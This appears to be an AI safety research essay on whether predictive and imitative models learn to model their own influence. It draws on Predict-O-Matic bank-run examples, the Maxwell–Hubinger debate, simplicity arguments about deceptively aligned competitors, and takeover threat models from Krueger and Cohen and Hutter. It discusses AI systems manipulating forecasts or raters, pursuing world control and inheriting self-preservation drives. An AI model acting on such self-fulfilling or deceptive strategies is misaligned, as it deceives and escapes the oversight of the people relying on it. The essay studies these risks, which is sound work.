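The break-even point is ten million self-referential tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 75 books of 100,000 words, a very small share of a training set this size. The required share also falls as the training set grows. With the same k and d, one token in a thousand would have to be self-referential in a training set of 10¹⁰ tokens, but only one in a million in a set of 10¹³. So predictors might leave themselves out in small training runs but not in large ones.

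The value of k is the least certain of these numbers, because k counts only the bits that the world model doesn't already contain. A model trained on a lot of text about computers, companies and chatbots may be able to describe one more chatbot by listing how it differs from the rest. If that reduces k to 10⁴ bits, the break-even share falls to 10⁻⁸, and the top row of the table becomes a tie. But general knowledge also reduces d, because if the model already predicts stories about chatbots well, information about this particular chatbot improves its predictions less.

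A system can also build a self-model one fact at a time. Facts differ in how many bits they take to encode and how many they save in prediction, so a system could learn its name and its maker long before it learned how depositors respond to its forecasts. Suppose that last fact took 1,000 bits to encode and saved 0.1 bits on each token it helped predict. The system would need more than 10,000 such tokens before the fact saved more bits than it took to encode. A predictor could easily have a self-model that leaves out its most important effects.

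The same inequality applies to the flag that marks the machine in the data as the one now making the prediction. If the present prediction can't affect the data, the flag saves nothing, because a third-person description gives the same probabilities. Then d is zero, and even a one-bit flag adds more bits than it saves. This is the strongest form of Maxwell's thesis. It fails if, as Hubinger replied, identifying with the self-model lets the network reuse machinery that it would otherwise have to store twice.

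### Which data describe the learner

The calculation depends on n, so it matters which data count as self-referential. The clearest case is text about the model being trained. Byrnes imagines that after his oracle cures cancer, it reads news stories about itself and maybe even its own source code. It would then model itself for the same reason that it models anything else in the news. He sees no reason why this self-model should correctly predict the oracle's own predictions. If the oracle were next asked for a cure for Alzheimer's, it might describe a scenario in which scientists in Mexico consult their self-unaware oracle. Byrnes would avoid this by asking only for cures found by people with no access to any AI oracle.

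Text about earlier models provides some information about the learner, because the learner belongs to the same family. How much it helps depends on how closely the learner resembles those models. For example, a report that the previous model often invented quotations may or may not be true of the learner.

A model's past outputs contain information about the model even when they never mention AI. If people publish what a model writes and the developer later collects those pages, the training data will contain the model's habits and errors, and representing those habits will help to predict them. Training therefore favors learning how the system writes, but the pages give little information about what readers did after reading them.

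Logs of a model's effects do contain that information, because they pair an output with what followed it. For example, a bank's records might show a forecast on Monday and withdrawals on Tuesday. These logs are the most direct evidence about I among the four kinds of data, although a news story about the bank run could serve the same purpose.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a system that predicts share prices while people secretly watch its expectations. When it expects a price to rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. The system's forecasts of falls are therefore wrong more often than its forecasts of rises, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Its influence shapes the prices in the data, but the data don't record that influence, so the system learns a false rule about share prices.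 If the people tell the system what they saw and did, it can learn that prices rose because people acted on its expectations.

### Data older than the learner

When developers fix the data before training begins, most of these sources are empty. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so it has no published outputs and has had no effects. The only sources left are announcements of the model and text about earlier models.

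The same timing means the model can't influence the answers. Byrnes calls this kind of learning "postdiction". When GPT-3, an early large language model, guessed the next word of a document during training, somebody had usually written that word years before, so no guess could change it. Lukas Finnveden, who had challenged Maxwell on whether training would favour dualism, accepted that with a fixed set of situations and outcomes the predictor would end up "pretty dualistic". He expected a different result for a system scored on events that happen after its forecasts, and Maxwell replied that he hadn't meant that kind of training.

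Byrnes published *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* two weeks after the oracle proposal, as a replacement for it. The new proposal relies on timing instead of self-unawareness. Developers would choose the data and their order in advance, train the model, and then freeze it. Byrnes reasoned that each step of gradient descent changes the model in a way that would have improved its prediction of a past example. If the model happened to develop a strategy for making future data easier to predict, later steps would be as likely to discard the strategy as to keep it. He later added a note saying he had become less confident in this part of the argument.

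The case for omission is strongest when the data are fixed, but it weakens with each generation of models. Once a developer releases a model, people write about it, publish its outputs and record what happened when they followed its advice. All of this can enter the data for the next model. These data predate the new model but describe something very like it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that such material makes up 10⁻⁸ of the first generation's data and that this share grows tenfold with each generation. With the numbers in the table, a self-model would break even in the third generation and save far more than it uses in the fourth. Training in stages has a similar effect within a single generation, because a developer can collect a half-trained model's outputs and use them in the next stage.

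The later models would learn a detailed description of their predecessors, but training on fixed text would not reward them for connecting it to themselves. Their world model could still contain nearly everything needed to make that connection, and one sentence in a prompt telling a model its name and version might supply the rest. Everything the model had learned about how people respond to such systems would then apply to its own output.

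### Two objections to the oracle

The commenter who raised the point about Solomonoff induction also objected more generally that a system can often predict the world better if it models its own effect on it. The share-price example supports this. A system that goes on learning after people begin to act on its outputs will make systematic errors until it represents its own influence. The objection is much weaker for a model trained on old text, because the model had no influence on anything in the text. So the objection refutes the general claim that predictors leave themselves out, but that claim could still hold for predictors trained on fixed data.

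The commenter also noted that one of Byrnes's examples, an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, sounds like a description of people, who are self-aware. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection, writing in the proposal that a real neocortex can learn about itself by moving muscles and observing the results. A child who drops a cup produces a record of an action and its effect, but a network reading old documents produces no such record, so the human case shows little about what the network would learn.

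The other objection was that nobody knows how to build a system that is certain to remain self-unaware, or how to tell in advance whether a given system will be. Byrnes answered that a system can discover its influence only if it knows both what it is doing, for instance that it has just written a 0 into a certain register, and how that affects the world. He proposed blocking the first kind of knowledge and treated this as a computer security problem.

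Another commenter doubted that cleaning the training data could remove all traces of a model, and gave an example from work at an advertising company. The company had removed personal details from its customer records to the standard that European law required. Its staff later found that they could still narrow each record down to about three people on average.

Attempts to block self-knowledge can also fail. Byrnes mentions that if a computer took longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, a learner with access to timing information would find the pattern and use it to predict hidden bits. It would then have learned something about its own hardware without reading about computers. He thought ordinary security practices could close such gaps. A timing pattern also contains no information about readers or depositors, so learning it would be far from modeling the system's influence.

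This objection weakens the case for the oracle as a safety plan more than it weakens the claim about inductive bias, because a safety plan needs a guarantee, while a default only has to hold in most cases. Byrnes also came to think that enforcing such a guarantee could make the system worse at its job. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he wrote that cutting off a system's information about itself might make it harder to build a good world model, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. For example, a system that could trace a belief to one unreliable website would know to drop the belief if the website turned out to be wrong. If that kind of record-keeping improves predictions even on old text, some self-knowledge would be useful enough to learn without any training documents about the learner. But knowing where a belief came from is still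 much less than knowing how one's answers affect the people who read them.

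## The case that a simple model identifies itself with its own description

Hubinger's objection to Maxwell concerns a predictor that already has a self-model. Such a predictor stores information about how it predicts both in the machinery that produces its forecasts and in the part of its world model that describes a machine producing them. Hubinger argued that training favours simple models and would therefore merge the two. The merged model would have what Maxwell called an ego.

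### The exchange between Hubinger and Maxwell

Maxwell and Hubinger argued about this in the comments on Maxwell's 2019 post. Maxwell accepted that training mostly favours simple functions, but he thought Hubinger was assuming his conclusion. Most training data contain nothing about the model or the algorithm that trains it, so there is usually no information about the model to compress.

Hubinger replied that in that case the predictor would have no reason to build any self-model, dualist or otherwise. His argument was about a predictor that has to build a self-model because its data contain enough information about the predictor itself. He also thought Maxwell's comparison with brains missed the point. People have poor models of their brains but very good models of themselves, and they connect those models with their own actions without knowing any neuroscience.

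Maxwell then asked where the second copy was. He thought the prediction machinery was code, which was not part of the information that training compresses. He compared Hubinger's argument to expecting a zip program to shrink its own source code to very few bytes because it "already knows about itself". A zip program shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier ones. It can't point to its own code, because that code isn't in the file.

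Hubinger answered that training keeps the model short, and that the length of the dataset doesn't matter. A modern predictor has no separate, handwritten prediction program. In GPT-2, an early language model, programmers specified only the general architecture, and training produced everything about how the model predicts. Both copies are therefore inside the model, where the simplicity bias acts on them.

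Maxwell and Hubinger are each right about one part of the total description length of the model and the data. The data determine whether a self-model is worth having, as Maxwell said. Once the model includes one, any duplication makes the model longer, as Hubinger said.

Maxwell agreed that a model trained on its own past predictions would find them very easy to predict, but he denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. He also doubted that a system can always use its own workings as a concept. He argued that a network trained by gradient descent is not necessarily good at predicting processes that resemble gradient descent, and that it would do terribly at predicting some of its own weights from the others. Hubinger thought this was the wrong test, because a network may not understand its weights, but it does understand its predictive process and therefore its output, so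 it does not need to store that information again.

Maxwell wondered whether they now agreed. He suggested that a predictor might find it unusually easy to model itself in some ways and still not treat itself as special. Similarly, someone who sees several staplers can save information by assuming they all work alike, without concluding that they are all the same stapler. To conclude that, the person would first have to notice a stapler each time, but Maxwell compared his own prediction machinery to "the water I'm swimming in". Hubinger disagreed, saying that pressure towards simple models would rule out dualism, and the exchange ended there.

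Maxwell's last point seems correct. A standard chess program predicts its opponent's reply by running its own evaluation from its opponent's side of the board. It uses the same machinery for both players, which is the compression Hubinger describes, but always keeps the two players' moves separate. A predictor could likewise use its own machinery to work out what "the Predict-O-Matic" will say and still represent the Predict-O-Matic as just another object.

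### How much a merger would save

Hubinger spoke of a "massive duplication of information". Neither he nor Maxwell estimated its size, so the comparison that follows is not theirs.

A network that uses most of its capacity cannot hold a complete duplicate of itself. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023), which describes how one network can run another inside itself, notes that the outer network must hold the inner one's weights among its own weights or in its activations (the numbers it computes while running). A network can do this for a much smaller network but not for all of itself. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) reports a related limit for networks of simple threshold units. A fixed network runs other networks stored as records, and some of these rebuild themselves exactly. The fixed network is not reproduced, because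 its own state doesn't fit in the window it uses for running the others. The paper leaves open whether a different construction could reproduce it.

The realistic alternative to merging is a coarse self-model, such as "a forecasting program made by this company, usually accurate, too gloomy about banks". Suppose this takes c bits. Reusing the prediction machinery takes r bits, which cover recognising when a passage is about this system, working out what input the system received, and passing that input to the machinery. Reuse gives better predictions, and saves e more bits than the coarse self-model on each of n tokens. Reuse then gives the shorter total only if

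ne > r − c

| Way of predicting the system's own outputs | Bits added to the model (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Complete second copy of the machinery | 100,000,000,000 |
| Reuse of the machinery | 100,000 |
| Coarse self-model | 10,000 |

With these invented numbers, merging takes nearly 100 billion fewer bits than a complete copy, but 90,000 more than the coarse self-model. If e is 0.1, the data must contain more than 900,000 tokens on which reuse helps to make up that difference. That is little text for a large training set, but these tokens have to depend on the details of what the system would output, and those in a news story that mentions the system in passing don't.

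Reuse sometimes requires almost nothing extra. If the training data contain text that a similar model wrote, a language model can predict it the same way it predicts any other text, without a self-model. Maxwell conceded that self-prediction is easy in this case.

Reuse can also make predictions worse when the data describe earlier models that work differently from the learner. If an earlier model often invented quotations and the new one seldom does, the new model will mispredict the earlier one by basing its predictions on what it would write itself. A separate description of the earlier model avoids this error. Reuse helps most when the data describe the present system, which is rare when developers fix the data in advance.

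### Whether a network can use itself as a step

The estimate for r assumed that one part of a network can call on another, as a computer program can call a function defined elsewhere. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers in one direction. By the time a late layer needs a result, the early layers that could compute it have already run.

Suppose a predictor with 48 layers must predict how many depositors will withdraw money on Tuesday. It first has to work out what the system will forecast on Monday, and then how depositors will react to that forecast. If the first step takes 30 layers and the second takes 20, the two don't fit in the network. They do fit if the second step takes only 15 layers, but the knowledge about depositors must then be available after layer 30. If the network learned to answer direct questions about depositors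 in its first 15 layers, it needs that knowledge again in later layers.

The same problem arises in questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The network must look up Bob's mother and then her boss. A program would store each fact once and use the same lookup twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested whether transformers do this. They trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on the relationships of up to 250,000 fictional people, then compared how much each model had learned with how much a model of its size can store.

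With 17 types of relationship, storing every two-step answer separately takes roughly 17 times as many bits as storing each fact once. Storing each fact twice, once for each step, takes about twice as many. When the models had to answer immediately, the results best fitted storing each fact twice. The models also failed on questions that used a fact in a position where it had never appeared in training, although they had seen every fact in a one-step question. This would be expected if the two steps used separate copies.

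The storage measurements are indirect. Johnston and colleagues measured a capacity of about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-step questions, whereas earlier work had suggested 2, and a direct search of the models' activations did not find the expected intermediate answers. The failures on new questions are stronger evidence, and other researchers have found them too.

Those failures count against Hubinger's claim that a network has no reason to encode the same information twice. A transformer needs the information at two depths, so it does have a reason. Another result from the same study challenges his opening premise, that training will take a simple and obvious compression when one exists. When each person in the data had only four relationships, some of Johnston and colleagues' small models memorised every two-step answer separately, even though they would have performed better by combining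 facts. The researchers suggest that these models filled their capacity with separate answers early on, and could then have learned the individual facts only by getting worse at the answers they already had.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside an eight-layer transformer. The network had usually found the intermediate person or object by the fifth layer. On one-step questions, the answer was already present by then, so the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. Those layers never learned to look up those facts, so they failed when a two-step question required it.

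Storing the facts in the right order across layers does not solve this by itself. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that forced a model to store the facts for the first step in earlier layers than the facts for the second. The model still failed to connect the two sets of facts.

Changing the architecture does help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers use the same parameters as the bottom four and ran the network twice, feeding the first result back in. The network then succeeded on every type of two-step question in their tests. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) had found a similar benefit from sharing parameters, although performance improved much more slowly on the harder questions than on the easier ones.

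These experiments used facts about people and objects, not self-models. A predictor's whole method is much larger than one fact, so reusing it within a single pass is probably harder. In an ordinary transformer, r may be close to the size of a copy of whatever part of the machinery the second step needs. If so, a modified version of Maxwell's comparison with the zip program works. The machinery is inside the object that training compresses, as Hubinger said, but the later layers cannot point to it.

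Writing out intermediate steps removes much of this difficulty. A language model that writes "the system will forecast 0.2" can take that sentence as input and use all its layers again to work out how depositors will react. Johnston and colleagues found that models trained to write the intermediate answer stored about as much as expected if they learned each fact only once, although they still failed on some new questions. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger for systems that reason in text before they answer.

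*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even this falls short of true introspection. Its definition requires a system to simulate its own self-modelling to any depth, but a single pass through a transformer can compute only to a limited depth. Written reasoning adds more passes, but they work on the text the model has produced, not on the functions its weights compute. This limit matters little for the merging argument, because Hubinger claimed only that a predictor would reuse what it knows about its predictive process and its output, which takes just one level of reuse.

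### When a crude self-model is accurate enough

Maxwell's other reason to doubt that a predictor would model itself in detail was that this would require an endless series of simulations. Bunthut's example of the metal box that maximises paperclips answered this, because the predictor needs only a one-sentence theory of the box. Bunthut wrote that "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple."

The example also weakens the merging argument, which Bunthut did not discuss. Merging is worthwhile only if the coarse self-model makes errors that reuse would correct. If the system makes its coarse self-model true by acting on it, there are no errors to correct, and e is zero.

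The bank-run function from Oesterheld and colleagues, which has self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, is a simple example. Suppose the predictor's theory is that the box always gives the most pessimistic forecast that will come true. It concludes that the box will forecast 0.9 and that depositors will react, making the bank fail with probability 0.9. It therefore forecasts 0.9, which is correct and confirms the theory. If its theory were that the box always gives the most optimistic such forecast, it would forecast 0.1, and that theory would be confirmed in the same way. Whichever theory it starts with, later experience gives it no reason to switch to a more detailed model of itself.

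This works only for theories that remain true when the system acts on them. In the earlier straight-line example, a predictor that predicts the box will output 0.35 outputs a different number, so its theory is wrong. If it keeps learning from its own forecasts, it settles at 0.8, and one number then describes the box perfectly. Data fixed in advance doesn't correct the theory in this way.

Demski made the less extreme point, in reply to Maxwell, that a predictor can have a good guess about its forecast without knowing it exactly in advance, because its past forecasts may have made the next one fairly predictable. The guess gets worse if the forecasts change quickly, or if the predictor starts to anticipate its own changes.

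Small networks show a measurable version of the effect in Bunthut's example. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews while also predicting some of their own internal activations. The penalty for poor self-prediction was the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations. Training could reduce this penalty by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

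Adding self-prediction made the networks simpler on all three tasks. Their final weights varied less, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used was lower. On the digit task, strengthening the self-prediction penalty lowered this estimate further, except in the smallest networks, where a heavy penalty prevented them from learning to classify properly.

This result doesn't establish that a model with a self-model is shorter overall, because Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring complexity. Their figures therefore leave out part of the complexity that the self-model adds. The networks were also explicitly rewarded for predicting themselves, and nothing they predicted depended on their effects on anyone. The experiment supports Bunthut's idea that a system can become easier to describe by describing itself, but it doesn't show that the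 description merges with the mechanism it describes.

Bunthut also considered whether users could avoid the paperclip problem by asking what would happen if they took a particular action. This may fail because, in most situations where they take the action, they may be following the box's advice. Asking about an action they would take immediately, before any new information can arrive, might avoid the problem for one user, but Bunthut did not think it would help when several people each act on forecasts from their own predictors.

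### From self-model to choosing by results

Participants in the debate tend to treat three steps as one: having a self-model, identifying oneself with what the self-model describes, and using one's influence to choose among outputs. In the straight-line bank example, the forecast is different at each step.

| What the forecaster does | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaves itself out of its world model | 0.2 |
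| Has a self-model and expects "the machine" to say 0.35 | about 0.46 |
| Identifies with the machine and looks for a forecast that will be true once published | 0.8 |
| Compares possible forecasts by their expected error and picks the best | 1 |

The merging argument starts at the second row, so it doesn't show whether the data will produce a self-model. If they produce a detailed one, and the architecture lets the system use its machinery more than once, the argument gives a good reason to expect shared machinery. But the third row also requires identification, and a system can share machinery without it. The chess program does, and a forecaster could do the same when it predicts "the machine's" output from last week.

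Shared machinery makes identification easier when the question is about the forecast the system is now forming. A forecaster that reasons in text could work through the earlier sequence from 0.2 towards 0.8 within a single answer, calculating the effect of each draft forecast before writing the next. It could stop when the numbers settle, which avoids the endless series of simulations that worried Maxwell. It still needs to connect the number it is about to give with the number the depositors will read, but that connection might take very few bits once everything else is in place.

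Demski thought the boundary between stumbling on such a forecast and searching for it was blurred. He imagined a person who often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The predictor learns which answers work as suggestions, and the person becomes steadily more predictable, although neither was aiming for this. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it can compute the end result directly instead of reaching it over many conversations.

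To reach the last row, a system that has identified itself must also compare forecasts by their results. This takes the S bits for search in the earlier sum, unless the network already has a search it can reuse. Knowing that it is the machine in the newspaper doesn't give the system a reason to compare forecasts this way. Hubinger asked why Maxwell would be reassured if a predictor related to itself as a neuroscientist relates to their own brain, since neuroscientists are agents with goals. But neuroscientists would have goals even if they knew nothing about brains, so the comparison doesn't show that goals come from self-identification.

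Identification does create an opportunity to choose. Demski pointed out that a system that deliberately makes its forecasts self-consistent has "handles" on the world whenever more than one forecast would come true. If 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, something has to determine which one the newspaper prints. That could be something arbitrary, such as the number the calculation starts from, and the merging argument gives no reason to expect the system to choose based on what happens to the bank.

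## The case that predictors and imitators never weigh consequences at all

On another view, a forecaster does not pick among outputs, so the question raised by the arguments so far, which effects it considers when it picks, does not arise. Suppose a bank's analyst has published forecasts for years, and a developer trains a network on her records to produce the forecast she would give. The network works out what the analyst would say and outputs it. It never compares possible forecasts by their consequences, so it needs no extra step to ignore its own influence. Hubinger's imitator of HCH works the same way, since it thinks about distant events only to work out what HCH would do.

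### Simulated planners

The analyst herself may weigh consequences. If she believes that a forecast of 0.8 would start a run on the bank, she may publish 0.2 to prevent it. An accurate imitator also outputs 0.2, and may have to reproduce her reasoning about depositors to do so. Its forecast then serves her plan to prevent the run, rather than a plan of its own.

We can tell the two cases apart by changing the facts without telling the analyst. Suppose depositors stop reading forecasts, and the network has this information but she doesn't. A network that chose 0.2 to calm depositors would no longer have a reason to prefer it, while an imitator would still output 0.2 because she would still say it. A forecast's effects can change an imitator's output only through what the analyst believes about them.

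A 2022 analysis of myopic imitators, written under Hubinger's mentorship, defines myopia by treating a network as a collection of processes that generate candidate answers and evaluators that select among them. An evaluator is a "decision point" if the candidate it selects could become the system's final output. The system is myopic if no decision point selects candidates based on their long-term consequences. If the system imitates an analyst, an evaluator inside its model of her can still use long-term consequences, because it selects among her thoughts rather than the system's answers.

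The definition needs a clear line between candidate answers and the other information in the network, and the author concedes that a real network may not have such a line. The definition also leaves out the generators. A generator that proposed only manipulative answers would narrow the choice as effectively as an evaluator that preferred them.

### How many bits an imitator needs

The same analysis examines whether a strong preference for short programs would favour myopic imitators over "deceptively aligned" competitors, a kind of full consequentialist that imitates well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

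Its assumptions are strict. It assumes that the trained network closely approximates a program that can define a function once and call it from anywhere, and that the network contains an interpreter that runs algorithms written in terms of the network's own concepts. It also assumes that pre-training on a large general dataset produces a world model made of reusable functions, and that fine-tuning on the imitation task adds an algorithm that calls them. Training then amounts to a random draw from all the algorithms that fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, within generous limits on length and running time, where the relative odds of any two depend only on their lengths.

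Under these assumptions, pre-training has already produced W, the model of the world. It has probably produced much of S as well, since a model of people has to include people who search for good plans. The remaining complexity is in pointing to the right parts.

The imitator's algorithm can be a single call to a function that predicts how a person responds, given the situation, a description of that person and the input. The author expects any very capable world model to contain such a function, because people are a prominent part of the world.

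The length of the call depends on how many bits it takes to name each thing in it. An efficient code gives short names to whatever the program mentions often, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. As a first approximation:

bits needed to name x ≈ −log₂(mentions of x / mentions of everything)

A function that accounts for one mention in 1,024 has a 10-bit name, and one mentioned half as often has an 11-bit name. Some names tend to follow others, so the best code would also use context, with fewer bits for a name where it is predictable.

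These differences matter because the author expects each extra bit to halve an algorithm's chance of being the one that training finds. A gap of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one (2²⁰). The author supports this with an analogy to finding a particular string inside a long random one, but says it may not hold for real networks.

An imitator that makes mistakes on the fine-tuning data has to store a correction for each one. Suppose it is 20 bits shorter than its rival and each correction takes 5 bits. Four mistakes make the two equal in length, and a fifth makes the rival shorter. With a large fine-tuning set, accuracy could therefore matter more than the length of any name. The analysis doesn't let the network compress its corrections, because a compressed set of corrections is a further algorithm, possibly one of the dangerous ones, but real training has no such rule. According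 to the analysis, a network made to use a safe but imperfect function may still learn an unsafe one to fill the gaps.

Under these assumptions, myopic imitators usually win. There are two leading candidates. The first is the straightforward human imitator, which seems to have good properties but sometimes loses because it can't use a certain "Goodhart-style exploit", a way to score well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The second predicts the contents of the training set and generalises terribly in some cases.

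Both problems could arise if a clerk miscopied some of the analyst's forecasts, although this example isn't the author's. A system that imitates the analyst gives the analyst's number and loses points wherever the clerk got it wrong, so a system that predicts the clerk's records scores better in training. After training there are no more records, and its output depends on how it extrapolates them.

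The author is "quite confident" that the assumptions don't hold for current deep learning systems, which seem to work more by circuits and interpolation than by programs of this kind. The author also presents the method as more valuable than the results. Johnston and colleagues found evidence that transformers store some facts twice, which is a specific reason for doubt. Program length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity for gradient descent.

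### How training data change the length of a name

If frequent use shortens names, the length of an algorithm depends partly on what the training data are about. The author calls this the salience hypothesis and distinguishes three versions. The weak version is only that the relative lengths of two algorithms can depend on how often tasks and concepts appear in the data. In the strong version, doubling the number of training examples that need a concept shortens its name by one bit. The intermediate version adds the condition that the new examples use the concept in new ways.

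The author doubts the strong version most. The formula counts mentions inside the network's program, and more training text on a subject doesn't automatically add mentions. It might do so indirectly, if the network models common subjects in more detail and other parts of the program then refer to those models more often.

Publishing a description of an algorithm could have a larger effect. Suppose an algorithm consists of four names of 15 bits each, so it takes 60 bits to write out. If people discuss it online, a network that predicts their discussions will acquire a concept of it. Even if the algorithm is only one of the trillion most notable things in the world model, a pointer to it takes about 40 bits. On the author's assumptions, saving 20 bits makes training about a million times more likely to find the algorithm.

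The published post omits the ranking of algorithms out of concern that describing the deceptive competitors online could remove the myopic imitators' advantage. The ranking is in a separate document that people can open easily but simple web crawlers can't.

On the strong version, the general mix of data also matters. Human writing is full of examples of people responding to things, so the human-response function should have a short name. Text about AI systems that pursue goals is much rarer but growing. If it became about a thousand times more common relative to everything else, the names of the concepts involved would become 10 bits shorter.

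### Whether an optimiser is simpler than a person

David Krueger (2019) gave the main counterargument in *imitation learning considered unsafe*. A flexible model with a preference for simplicity, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn an approximation of the process that produces them, and that process involves planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the model may end up planning with the wrong aims. For example, the person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the AI might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger said he was quite uncertain how much this mattered. He also noted that the problem arises with any target that plans over a long horizon, not just humans.

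*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) calls this the simplicity of optimality argument. In its restatement, "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will explain some human actions as optimal ways of achieving X and will act optimally itself in similar situations. The optimal way to achieve X, by this argument, typically involves taking control of humanity and using every available resource to make sure X is achieved.

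Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to model the whole dataset. If the actions in a few contexts happen to be optimal, a model that treats people as people everywhere is simpler than one that adds special rules for those contexts. Nor could anyone collect a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them. They also say the argument uses "competence" in two senses. In training, it means sensible, goal-directed behaviour of the kind people show, but when the system acts, it means taking over the world. No human has ever taken over the world, so the two are easy to tell apart from the data.

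Krueger's example of the missing time limit is harder to dismiss, because dropping the limit changes behaviour much less than a takeover would. Whether it holds depends on total code length, the measure used earlier for self-models. Suppose the limit takes 10 bits to specify, so the unlimited planner is 10 bits shorter, and the records include occasions when the person passed up a plan whose benefits would have come only after the limit. If the faithful model gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.5 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.01, each such occasion takes log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 5.6, more bits to encode with the planner, so two of them outweigh its 10-bit advantage.

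| Revealing occasions in the data | Net advantage of the unlimited planner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits |
| 1 | about 4.4 bits |
| 2 | about −1.3 bits |
| 10 | about −46 bits |

Broad records of human life must contain a great many revealing occasions, since people constantly neglect their own distant interests. This supports Cohen and Hutter's argument when the model is trained on most of the internet. A narrow dataset, such as one analyst's forecasts, might contain no such occasions. Broad pre-training would then help only if the network used its general knowledge of people to model the analyst.

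It is also unclear whether training finds the better explanation. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make a small edit if doing so would give it a better model. Some of the transformers that Johnston and colleagues trained didn't, but those were tiny, so the result may not carry over to advanced systems.

Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, considers an imitator that can't match its target even approximately. Its behaviour then depends on how it approximates a goal it can't meet. The most obvious method is maximisation, for instance by looking for the action that a rater would score as most like the intended behaviour. Christiano considers this a sensible fallback, although he would like to avoid some of its problems. But this method brings back a search over outputs, and if the rater sees those outputs, the system can raise its score by influencing the rater.

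Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted its extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would accept extinction. This also doesn't show that imitators are harmless, since people lie and manipulate, and a good imitation of them will do the same.

### Planning routines inside an imitator

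Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. This is hard to deny. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. An imitator simulating a person who wants to manufacture computers might run the routine with keystrokes as the actions. The routine returns keystrokes that would send emails and spend money if typed, but returning them inside the simulation does neither. The plan would take effect only if the available actions were changes to the computer's own memory, and imitating people never requires giving the routine those actions.

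Yudkowsky argued earlier that a predictor might do planning of its own. Predicting well may require deciding what to think about next, and those decisions serve the goal of accuracy. A part of the network that makes them might infer that it could predict better if it controlled the world.

Cohen and Hutter compare two models that this part could have of its own choices. In the simpler one, a choice affects only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the other, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both models fit everything so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on its surroundings before it finishes.

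Proponents of this view argue that the second model needs an extra rule connecting each possible choice to the state of the computer, and that this rule takes bits to specify. A good predictor already knows a lot about Earth, including its computers, so one might object that the second model adds nothing. They reply that knowledge of Earth covers what the computer actually does, but an agent comparing actions also needs to know what would happen if the computer did something else.

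This rule does the same job as the flag that Maxwell's predictor lacked. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate the rule's length. If it took 40 bits, like the pointer to a published algorithm, it would be negligible compared with the length of a world model. But if nothing in the data rewarded the rule and each bit halved the odds, those 40 bits would make the second model about a trillion times less likely.

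The argument fails for a system that searches the web or runs code while it is still reasoning, because its intermediate choices affect the outside world and it may see the results.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a planner has to know the consequences of its possible actions but doesn't have to identify itself with any part of the world, and current planning programs seem not to. If so, a system could compare forecasts by what each would cause without ever concluding that it is the machine in the newspaper. Evidence that a network doesn't identify itself this way would then not show that it ignores its influence.

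They give a separate argument against the deceptive competitor that relies less on simplicity. Such a system must contain one part that predicts what a human would do and another that decides whether to do the same. During training, the second part always does. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace it with a constant or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the two parts share parameters, although they expect the same pressure there too.

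### Building a disinterested predictor

If prediction can be separated from choice, a developer might do so deliberately. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to attempt this with a design called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent but to have limited goal-directedness and affordances.

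LawZero doesn't want to build an imitator. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio doubts that imitating humans is still wise, given their biases and capacity for deception. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that learning to imitate human text plausibly means learning human drives, including self-preservation. This is compatible with Cohen's other paper, because a system can copy a person's wish to survive without threatening humanity's existence.

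The design therefore changes the data. When a bank chairman says "the bank is sound", the dataset records that the chairman said so on a certain date. Whether the bank is sound is treated as an unknown, and the Predictor, the network at the centre of the design, must assign it a probability. Users can then ask about the bank itself instead of what somebody would say about it.

The Predictor has to model its own influence, because Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions about what would happen if the system published a given forecast. In terms of the earlier sum, it includes both W and I but doesn't use S to choose its answers.

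The Predictor would report that the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.75p if the forecast p is published. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that equals the reported chance, and finds 0.8. If several forecasts matched, say 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the scaffold would choose among them by an explicit rule that people can audit. The rule could favour 0.1, because the bank would then probably survive. The scaffold, rather than the Predictor, therefore makes the choice that the merging argument left open.

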